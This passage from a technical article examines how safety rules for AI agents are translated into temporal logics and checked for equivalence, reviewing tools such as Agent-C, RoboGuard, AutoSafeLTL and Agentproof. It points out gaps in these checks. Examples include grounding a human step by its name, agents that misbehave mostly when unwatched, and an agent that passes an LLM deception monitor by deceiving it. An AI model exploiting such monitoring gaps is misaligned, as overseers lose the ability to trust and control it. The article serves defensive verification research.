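- In e, d, –, …, the lookup finds an account that does not own the order. The sentence permits this too, and the formal rule forbids it.
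- In t, –, …, the agent does some other task, such as cancelling an order, without confirming anything. The sentence forbids this and the formal rule permits it.

The last difference would disappear if every other tool had its own rule. Fixing the first difference requires putting the "or" inside a single rule. Adding a separate rule for name and zip code would make things worse, because an agent has to obey all its rules and would then need both lookups.

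The second difference seems to improve on the sentence, since a shop is unlikely to want one customer to read another's orders. But a grader who used the literal sentence as the reference would count the difference as an error.

| Decision | Example | Would the equivalence test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Are a name and zip code enough? | z, d, –, … | Yes |
| Does the rule cover every tool? | t, –, … | Yes |
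| Does one confirmation cover several tasks? | e, t, t, –, … | Only if the two formulas answer it differently |
| Must the customer own the order? | e, d, –, … | Only if e and m are separate propositions |
| Does finding an account confirm who is typing? | A stranger gives Sofia's email address | No |
| Which tool calls count as tasks? | A lookup fails because of a typing error | No |

The last two rows concern grounding. Agent-C's rule accepts any email address, so it checks that an account exists and owns the order, but not that the person in the chat owns the account. The meaning of t matters just as much. If t covers every tool call, a failed lookup counts as a task performed before confirmation, so a customer who mistypes an address causes a violation. If two translators wrote identical formulas but only one counted lookups as tasks, Spot would still report the formulas as equivalent.

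Another τ-bench rule requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula is G(r → (s ∨ g)), where r stands for a refund, s for "same payment method" and g for "gift card". The formula leaves little room for a logical mistake, so nearly all the difficulty lies in the grounding. Agent-C treats g as true if the name of the payment method contains the text "gift_card", a condition that Kamath and colleagues call a faithful translation. The condition doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, though the refund tool itself might.

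An equivalence test can reveal this gap if another translator uses a separate proposition, k, for "an existing gift card on the customer's account". Under the assumption that k implies g, the test finds a trace where the refund goes to something with "gift_card" in its name that is not such a card. Giving both translators the same list of propositions makes their formulas easy to compare but hides this kind of disagreement.

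Kamath and colleagues report that leading language models can write Agent-C rules from English, so developers need not learn the Agent-C language. Developers would still have to make the decisions in the table, or notice how the model had made them.

### Soteria: people check each clause

In Soteria, a language model drafts the rules from the policy and tool descriptions. People inspect the drafts and write any missing rules. They also check the policy clause by clause to make sure that each rule about changing data has at least one formula, if the record of tool calls can show whether the agent obeyed that rule. They do this once for each domain and reuse the result for every task.

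This procedure is good at finding forgotten rules, but a clause can have a formula that is too weak. One airline rule requires the agent to check that no flight on a reservation has been flown before cancelling it. Soteria's formula requires an earlier check of the same reservation that gave the right answer. Let v mean that a check finds no flown flights, w that a check finds one, and c that the agent cancels. For a single reservation, the formula is

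G(c → Y O v).

It permits the trace v, w, c, –, …, in which the agent cancels even though its latest check found a flown flight. A stricter version requires the latest check to be favourable:

G(c → Y(¬w S v)).

An equivalence test between the two would produce such a trace. Flights rarely depart during a short chat, so the weaker formula may be good enough, but a reviewer could easily read it without noticing the choice.

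### Cedar: a language model judges the meaning

Mondl and colleagues automate the review. Gemini 3 Pro writes the Cedar rules, and ordinary software rejects those with bad syntax, unknown names, contradictions or no effect. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checks whether the rules match the original text. As in *NeuroNL2LTL*, these software checks miss many wrong formulas, so catching errors in meaning depends mostly on the second model.

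Mondl and colleagues tested their system on a synthetic policy of 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Other researchers had already written guardrails by hand for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded sessions and found that their Cedar rules would block more of them than the handwritten guardrails would. They attribute the difference to covering more of the policy.

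A rule that is too strong also raises the count. On ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules blocked 253 of the 259 sessions in which the agent tried to write data. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with before writing, and to get confirmation. The agents may never have taken these steps, since the benchmark has no safety policy of its own, or the rules may block every write even when the agent takes them. Replaying a session in which the agent does everything the policy requires would help show which explanation is right, because correct rules should allow it.

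Cedar also evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones. It could express the approval rule as reading D, G(a → h), if h means that an approval is in force. A program outside Cedar would then have to track h and decide, for example, whether an approval expires after one action. Mondl and colleagues plan to add rules about the order of actions.

### RoboGuard: a new formula for each map

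RoboGuard writes its formulas while the robot runs, so nobody can review them in advance. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. GPT-4o uses these rules and the robot's current map to write LTL formulas about particular objects and places. For example, when a person appears on the map, GPT-4o can add a formula that forbids the robot from going to that person.

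RoboGuard uses Spot to check the robot's plan against the formula, but not to check the formula itself. Ravichandran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the formula matching the designer's understanding of safety.

One of their own examples contains a mismatch. GPT-4o reasons that the robot shouldn't block a doorway, so if it goes there it must leave immediately. The formula it writes is

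G(doorway → F ¬doorway),

where "doorway" means that the robot goes to the doorway. This is equivalent to G F ¬doorway, so the robot may stay for an hour as long as it leaves eventually. On a finite plan, the formula requires only that the last step is somewhere else. "Immediately" would be G(doorway → X ¬doorway), and comparing the two gives the trace doorway, doorway, –, …. The model had already written its reason in English, so RoboGuard could formalise that sentence separately and test the two formulas for equivalence.

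In the same example, when the model had to answer without reasoning, it wrote a formula that is too strong in one respect and too weak in another, compared with the formula written with reasoning. It forbids the doorway completely and includes no requirement about the person on the map.

### AutoSafeLTL: testing inclusion in one direction

A formula for an instruction should be checked for whether it entails the safety rule, a relation also called language inclusion, not for whether it is equivalent to the rule. This is because an instruction such as "delete the old logs" specifies what the agent should achieve, while a safety rule limits how it may do so.

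Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, built a system called AutoSafeLTL around this test. Given fixed restrictions ψ₁, …, ψₙ, it looks for a formula φ for the instruction such that

L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ₁) ∩ … ∩ L(ψₙ).

A formula entails several restrictions together exactly when it entails each one, so the system can test them separately and avoid translating a long conjunction. It works as follows:

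1. GPT-4 translates a driving instruction into LTL, translates the formula back into English, and formalises that English again.
2. A language model called the aligner replaces propositions in the formula with similar ones from the restrictions.
3. Ordinary software checks the syntax.
4. Spot turns the formula and the restriction into Büchi automata, and a tool called RABIT tests inclusion.
5. If the test fails, RABIT returns a counterexample, which the formula permits and the restriction forbids. Another language model, the critic, explains it, and GPT-4 rewrites the formula.
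6. The system repeats the test until the formula passes, or gives up after 25 rounds.

Suppose the restriction is reading A of the approval rule, ¬a W h, and the instruction is to delete the old logs, which is an irreversible action. A first translation might be F a. It fails, with a, –, … as a counterexample. Several rewritten formulas would pass:

| Candidate | Entails ¬a W h? | What it requires |
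|---|---|---|
| F a | No | The agent deletes the logs at some point |
| F a ∧ (¬a W h) | Yes | The agent deletes the logs, but not before an approval |
| ¬a U h | Yes | An approval comes, but the agent need not delete anything |
| G ¬a | Yes | The agent never deletes the logs |
| false | Yes | No behaviour is acceptable |

Only the second candidate expresses both the instruction and the restriction. Passing the inclusion test shows that a formula is at least as strict as the restriction, which is true of every formula in the last four rows. Choosing among them would require a separate test against the instruction. Checking that φ also entails F a would rule out ¬a U h and G ¬a, and checking that some trace satisfies φ would rule out "false".

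A much simpler way to pass is to join the instruction's formula φ and the restriction ψ with "and". The conjunction φ ∧ ψ always entails ψ, so this guarantees compliance without a critic or any rewriting. The only remaining check is whether any trace satisfies the conjunction. If none does, the instruction conflicts with the restriction, and someone has to change the instruction. A language model could be useful for suggesting changes.

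Li and colleagues tested their system on 50 driving instructions written by a GPT model. Only one of the first translations passed the inclusion test. After repair, the system produced 36 formulas, taking six rounds on average. It took 15 rounds without the aligner and 11 without the critic, and both of these versions produced few results within the limit.

None of the 36 formulas violated the restriction, because the system is designed to output only formulas that pass. It produced none for the other 14 instructions, which Li and colleagues attribute to tool failures and cases where no compliant formula exists. They must mean no compliant formula that still expresses the instruction, since "false" entails everything and so always complies. In a separate assessment, they found that 88% of the outputs were consistent with the original instructions. Some of the others differed because the repair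 had added or changed steps to satisfy the restriction.

All these results depend on a single restriction, which is itself a badly formalised rule. With s for "straight for 500 metres", r for "right turn", l for "left turn", k for "straight for 1 kilometre" and d for "arrive at the destination", it is

G((s ∨ r) → (r → s → l)) → G(k ∧ d).

Li and colleagues explain it as if the arrows gave the order of a journey, which ends at the destination after a left turn. In LTL, an arrow means "if–then" at the same step. Reading r → s → l in the usual way, as r → (s → l), the restriction simplifies to

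F(r ∧ s ∧ ¬l) ∨ G(k ∧ d).

This restriction requires that the car at some step both turns right and drives straight, without turning left, or that it is arriving at its destination at every step, including the first. An ordinary trip with one manoeuvre per step meets neither condition, so it violates the restriction, and any formula that passes a correct inclusion test must forbid it.

Grouping the implications the other way gives F(s ∧ ¬l) ∨ G(k ∧ d). Any trip with a straight stretch of 500 metres and no left turn at that step satisfies this version, however dangerously the car drives otherwise. Neither version is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because any finite stretch of driving can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. The violation rate of 0% therefore gives no information about road safety.

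The aligner adds another risk because it changes propositions before the test. Suppose a model writes ¬a W q, where q means that the agent has *requested* approval. The inclusion test would correctly reject this formula, since the trace q, a, –, … satisfies it but violates ¬a W h. But if the aligner first classes q as similar to h and replaces q with h, the formula passes. Replacing a proposition is safe only if both names refer to the same thing in the real system.

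### Agentproof: how many agent rules can the test reach?

The automata test works for any rule that LTL can express. In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of how many agent rules meet that condition. Their tool checks the workflow graphs that developers use to lay out an agent's possible steps. They wrote 15 policies for areas such as privacy, communication and software deployment, drawing on sources such as European data-protection law. All 15 can be written in a small rule language with seven forms, which Xavier and colleagues describe as covering the safety fragment of LTL.

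That description depends on the tool's own definitions. In ordinary LTL, "whenever a happens, b happens then or later" is G(a → F b), which has a liveness requirement. Agentproof's rule `a -> F b` means something weaker: after a, b must happen before a happens again. As an LTL formula, its automaton corresponds to

G((a ∧ ¬b) → X(¬a W b)).

This is a safety property, and a trace satisfies it even if `a` happens once and `b` never follows. Agentproof's "until" is also weaker than the standard operator, because its automaton reports no violation if the awaited event never comes. Of the 15 policies, five use `a -> F b`, one uses a longer chain of the same kind, and one uses "until". Copying these into Spot with the standard operators would test different rules.

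The difference matters for the deployment approval policy, `deploy -> F approve`. Under Agentproof's definition, the first deployment needs no approval, and only a second one requires an approval between the two. Compared with ¬deploy W approve, which requires an approval before the first deployment, the policy is too weak because it permits deploy, –, …, and too strong because it forbids approve, deploy, deploy, –, ….

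The rule language cannot express reading A of the approval rule using only the propositions a and h. Consider two traces that both start with a long stretch where nothing happens. In one, an approval is followed by a long gap and then an action. In the other, the action comes first and the approval comes after the gap. If the initial stretch and the gap are both longer than any time limit in the rules, each basic form gives the same verdict on both traces, and so does every combination of the forms with "and" and "or". Reading A, however, permits one trace and forbids the other. Agentproof has a separate check that can require every path to a sensitive tool to pass through a human step, but it is not one of the seven forms.

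Even that check depends on grounding. Agentproof supports four agent frameworks, and for one of them it identifies human steps by looking for "human" in their names. It can therefore miss a human review step with another name, and it would count a step called "human_resources_lookup" as human review.

Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote both the policies and the rule language, so they were unlikely to propose policies that didn't fit. They also chose the policies to cover all seven forms. The result shows that many useful agent rules can be short and propositional, but it doesn't establish what share of real rules are. Since LTL can express far more than Agentproof's language, the automata test could still handle a rule that fits none of the seven forms.

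The examples from Agent-C and Soteria suggest a more serious limit. The rule about order details compares a lookup result with the owner of a particular order. The cancellation rule requires the check and the cancellation to concern the same reservation, and another Soteria rule requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of that reservation. With one order or reservation per session, a few propositions can represent these comparisons, as m did above. An agent that handles any number of orders in the same session needs a rule that distinguishes between them.

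## Requirements that linear temporal logic cannot state

An LTL formula uses a fixed list of propositions, so it can't track an unlimited number of orders. LTL also can't state safety requirements that compare one run with another, measure time or limit a probability. Logics exist for all of these, but equivalence is harder to decide in them than in LTL.

| Requirement | Logic | Can an algorithm decide equivalence for all formulas? |
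|---|---|---|
| Refund only the customer who paid | First-order temporal logic | No |
| Behave the same whether or not anyone is watching | HyperLTL | No, but it can for this rule |
| Stop within 200 milliseconds | Metric temporal logic | Not in continuous time, unless formulas avoid exact delays |
| Fail in fewer than 1% of cases | PCTL | No |

As in LTL, an algorithm for satisfiability would also decide equivalence, by testing whether φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ is satisfiable. "No" means that no program gives the right answer for every pair of formulas, though many individual pairs are still easy to check.

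### Refund only the customer who paid

First-order temporal logic adds "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) over objects such as customers and orders. The refund rule becomes

G ∀c ∀o (refund(c, o) → O paid(c, o)).

Whenever customer c gets a refund for order o, that customer has paid for that order. Variables can also repair the approval rule, whose four readings all omitted which action the human approved. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write it as G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a)). This formula can distinguish between actions only if the log identifies them separately. But when the researchers replayed recorded attacks against this general rule, they used the session number as a. Approval to delete one file would therefore have covered every other file in the session.

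Peyras, Brunel and Chemouil (2019) state in *A Bounded Domain Property for an Expressive Fragment* that satisfiability in this logic is not even semi-decidable. Even with unlimited time, no program is guaranteed to recognize every pair of equivalent formulas.

If the number of objects is fixed, the automata test works again. Each "for all" becomes an "and" over the objects, and each "there exists" becomes an "or". Suppose a model writes a candidate that requires only that *someone* paid for the order:

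G ∀c ∀o (refund(c, o) → O ∃d paid(d, o)).

Take one order and two customers, with p₁ and p₂ for their payments and r₁ and r₂ for their refunds. The formulas expand to

- reference: G((r₁ → O p₁) ∧ (r₂ → O p₂))
- candidate: G((r₁ ∨ r₂) → O(p₁ ∨ p₂))

Spot can compare these formulas. The trace p₁, r₂, –, … distinguishes them because the first customer pays and the second gets the refund. With only one customer, both formulas expand to G(r₁ → O p₁), so the test would wrongly report them as equivalent.

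For this pair, two customers and one order are enough to reveal any difference between the reference and the candidate. The reference entails the candidate, so they can differ only on a trace that satisfies the candidate but violates the reference. Such a trace can be reduced to the order in question, the customer who wrongly got the refund and the first customer who paid for that order, because removing everyone else's payments and refunds leaves the candidate true and the reference false.

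Other formulas have no such limit. The formula G ∃c (pays(c) ∧ X G ¬pays(c)) means that at every step some customer makes their last payment. This requires a new customer at every step, so the expanded formula is equivalent to "false" for any finite number of customers, although the original is not. Peyras and colleagues identify classes of formulas for which a sufficient number of objects can be computed in advance, which makes the finite test conclusive for those classes.

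*On Finite Domains in First-Order Linear Temporal Logic* (Kuperberg, Brunel and Chemouil, 2016) shows that the length of the expansion grows in proportion to |φ| · nᵏ, where |φ| is the length of the original formula, n is the number of objects and k is the depth of quantifier nesting. The reference has k = 2, so ten objects give about 100 copies of its inner part and 100 objects give about 10,000. The LTL test can take time exponential in the expansion's length. With no limit on nesting, the problem needs exponential memory in the worst case, even with two objects.

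### Behave the same whether or not anyone is watching

A single trace can't violate this requirement, because a violation consists of a difference between two runs. HyperLTL therefore adds quantifiers over traces. Let q mean that the user asks for a deletion and a that the agent takes an irreversible action, and write q₁ for "q is true on trace π₁". (A real rule would list all the relevant inputs and actions.) One version is

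∀π₁ ∀π₂ (G(q₁ ↔ q₂) → G(a₁ ↔ a₂)).

Any two runs with the same requests must have the same actions. The formula doesn't mention watching, but it covers every pair in which someone watches one run and not the other. It has the same form as observational determinism, a security property that Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016), in *Deciding Hyperproperties*, use as an example. They also give a slightly stronger version, which here becomes

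∀π₁ ∀π₂ ((a₁ ↔ a₂) W ¬(q₁ ↔ q₂)).

The stronger version requires the actions to match until the requests differ. Telling the two versions apart requires a *set* of traces, such as one trace where nothing happens and another, a, q, –, …, where the agent deletes something before anyone asks. The first version permits this set because the requests differ at the second step, and it allows the actions to differ even if the requests differ only later. The stronger version forbids the set because the actions differ before the requests do.

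Finkbeiner and Hahn proved that equivalence is decidable for formulas like these, whose quantifiers are all "for all" or all "there exists". To test whether the first version entails the second, look for two traces that violate the second. The first version must hold for every pair drawn from those two traces, including each trace paired with itself. No other traces matter, because a rule about all pairs stays true when traces are removed. Treating q₁, q₂, a₁ and a₂ as four ordinary propositions turns the search into an LTL satisfiability test:

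(G(q₁ ↔ q₂) → G(a₁ ↔ a₂)) ∧ ¬((a₁ ↔ a₂) W ¬(q₁ ↔ q₂)).

Only 2² = 4 pairs need to be considered here, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of quantifiers. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) compares rules that limit how many different outputs a system can give for one input. An existing tool took 25.7 seconds to test whether a limit of six implies a limit of three, which involves 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. With a limit of seven instead of six, the tool timed out after a minute.

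Both versions may be too strict for a language model, which can respond differently to the same request by chance. A more realistic rule is that anything the agent does could also happen while someone is watching. With w for "someone is watching", this is

∀π₁ ∃π₂ G(w₂ ∧ (q₁ ↔ q₂) ∧ (a₁ ↔ a₂)).

An agent that misbehaves only when nobody is watching violates this rule. But an agent that misbehaves in half of its unwatched runs and one in a million of its watched runs can satisfy it, because the formula does not measure how often misbehavior occurs.

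Changing ∀∀ to ∀∃ also makes equivalence undecidable. Finkbeiner and Hahn showed that ∀∃ formulas can encode Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. The problem asks whether copies of given tiles can be laid in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same word. The formula requires that for every trace containing a row of tiles, another trace contains the same row without its first tile. *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable* (2023) shows that the full logic is harder still.

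Theorem provers can still settle some of these comparisons. Beutner and Finkbeiner's tool FOLHyper translates HyperLTL into first-order logic without time. It proved in 0.23 seconds that one well-known security property implies another under an added assumption. Both properties mix universal and existential quantifiers. The tool works best when the part after the quantifiers is a safety property. It failed on a formula that only an infinite set of traces can satisfy.

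### Stop within 200 milliseconds

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time limits to the operators. If b means that someone presses the stop button and s that the agent has stopped, the rule is

G(b → F[0,200] s),

with times in milliseconds. Alur and Henzinger proved around 1990 that satisfiability in full MTL is undecidable when time is continuous. The difficulty comes from exact delays, as in "exactly 200 ms later". Any number of events can fit into 200 ms of continuous time, and a formula can require a copy of each one exactly 200 ms later. The events can then serve as the memory of a computer with no limit on its size.

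Alur, Feder and Henzinger showed soon afterwards that satisfiability becomes decidable if every time limit is an interval longer than a single instant, a fragment called metric interval temporal logic (MITL). MITL includes both the stop rule and its negation, so an algorithm can compare the rule with any other MITL formula. When every interval starts at zero or has no end, as here, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL. Ouaknine and Worrell proved in 2005 that satisfiability in full MTL is also decidable on finite logs of time-stamped events, though the computation required in the worst case is enormous.

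Many tools avoid continuous time by counting steps. If each step lasts 10 ms, the rule becomes G(b → F≤20 s), which is ordinary LTL because F≤20 s abbreviates s ∨ X s ∨ … ∨ X²⁰ s. But rounding can change the verdict. If someone presses the button at 3 ms and the agent stops at 205 ms, the delay is 202 ms, which breaks the rule, yet the two events are only 20 steps apart. A limit of 19 steps would catch every such breach, but it would also reject an agent that stops at 201 ms when the button was pressed at 5 ms, a delay of 196 ms, which is within the rule's 200 ms.

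Counting steps can also make different formulas equivalent. F(0,10) s means that the agent has stopped at some moment strictly between 0 and 10 ms from now. With 10 ms steps there is no such moment, so the formula is equivalent to "false".

### Fail in fewer than 1% of cases

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes Markov chains, which are systems that move from state to state with fixed probabilities. With f for "a task fails", one translation is

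P<0.01[F f],

meaning that the probability of ever failing is below 1%. But "cases" may refer to individual tasks. If t means that a task starts and each task takes one step, that reading is

P≥1[G(t → P<0.01[X f])].

An agent that fails each task independently with probability 0.5% satisfies the second formula. Over 1,000 tasks, its chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, so it violates the first. An agent that has a 0.5% chance of entering a state where its next task is certain to fail, and otherwise never fails, satisfies the first formula but violates the second. Whichever formula is the reference, the other is therefore both too weak and too strong.

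No algorithm can make such comparisons in general. The decidability of PCTL satisfiability was an open problem for over 30 years. *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable* (2024) showed that the problem is undecidable, even when only finite Markov chains are allowed as models. Chodil and Kučera (2025), in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic*, proved that the general problem is highly undecidable even for formulas whose only temporal operators are F and G. Their formulas simulate a machine with two counters, storing each counter's value as a pair of probabilities. The problem is decidable if formulas can only compare probabilities with 0 and 1. Such formulas can express "never fails" but not "fails in fewer than 1% of cases".

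FRET's probabilistic extension relies on testing its translator instead. Mavridou and colleagues put the new probability field just before the timing, as in the requirement that "whenever" an aircraft meets an obstacle on the runway, the system must detect it "with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks". They decided against applying the probability to the whole sentence because, if obstacles appeared on only one flight in 100,000, a detector that never worked would satisfy the rule.

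The extension raises the number of templates from 160 to 560. To check them, a program generates small random Markov chains, and an oracle determines whether each chain should satisfy the requirement. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then evaluates the formula on the same chain. These tests revealed a formula that imposed no constraint when a mode never ended. The tests are not exhaustive, and the proof shows only that the formulas are well formed.

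According to the published description, the oracle multiplies the probabilities along each path that meets the requirement and compares each product with the limit, whereas PCTL adds the probabilities of all such paths first. If a chain has only two paths, equally likely, and both lead to a response, each path has probability 0.5 but the probability of a response is 1. Either the code adds the probabilities in a step that the description omits, or the oracle gives wrong answers for chains like this one.

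Neither the tests nor an equivalence check could catch a wrong number in the original requirement. One English requirement in the aircraft study gives the detection probability as "greater than 0.99%", while its FRETish version has 0.9999. The English figure is probably a mistake, but only someone who knows what the engineers wanted can confirm that.

### What partial tests can show

When no algorithm can decide equivalence, software can still search for a difference within fixed limits. For data, it can try one object, then two, then three. *MGHyper* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and Hans, 2019) looks for a finite set of traces that separates two HyperLTL formalisations of the same property. *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (Křetínský and Rotar, 2018) describes earlier work that uses an SMT solver to check whether a PCTL formula has a model of a given size. Applying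 this method to φ ∧ ¬ψ would search for a Markov chain of that size that satisfies φ but not ψ.

Limiting the length of traces also lowers the worst-case computational complexity of several decidable fragments of first-order temporal logic, as Artale (2022) shows in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*. If a search within such limits finds no difference, that proves only that none exists within them, unless a separate argument shows that the limits are large enough, as for the two customers above.

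Sampling random traces gives weaker evidence. If two formulas agree on 3,000 independent samples, we can be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than about 0.1% of traces from the same source. But the traces that matter may be rarer than that. Readings A and B of the approval rule differ only on the trace where nothing ever happens. If a and h are each true half the time, a random ten-step trace has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being that one. Samples should therefore include hand-picked cases, such as idle sessions and events at the same step.

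### Do not deceive the user

The requirement that an agent never deceive the user is simple to write as G ¬d, where d means that the agent deceives the user. The difficulty is grounding d, which means deciding when it is true. Two translators could both write G ¬d even if one counts every false statement as deception and the other counts only deliberate attempts to mislead. An equivalence test would not reveal this difference because the formulas are identical.

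An agent's log records the text of its messages but not whether they are deceptive. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues say their kind of monitoring cannot check rules about the meaning of free text. Even turning a message into a claim that software could check is largely unsolved. In *SoK* (2026), Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues reviewed 121 works related to formal methods in fact-checking and found none that formally specified that step. A claim such as "sales are rising" needs a period, a measure and a population before anyone can check it.

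A richer logic doesn't remove this difficulty. Temporal logics of knowledge can express "the agent says p while knowing that p is false", which comes closer to describing deception than G ¬d does. But someone still has to determine whether a particular message says p and what the agent knows.

Developers can instead check a narrower rule. Suppose the agent must report test results in a fixed form. Let c mean that it reports a pass and t that the latest test run passed. Then G(c → t) forbids false reports of success, and software can check it. If every such false report counts as deception, G ¬d entails G(c → t). The narrower rule is still too weak as a translation of the original, because an agent that follows it could deceive the user about something else.

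Another option is to have a language model flag deceptive messages and require G ¬e, where e means that the model has flagged one. Because e is observable, monitors and equivalence tests work again. However, the requirement is then only that the agent avoid being flagged, which it could also do by deceiving the model.
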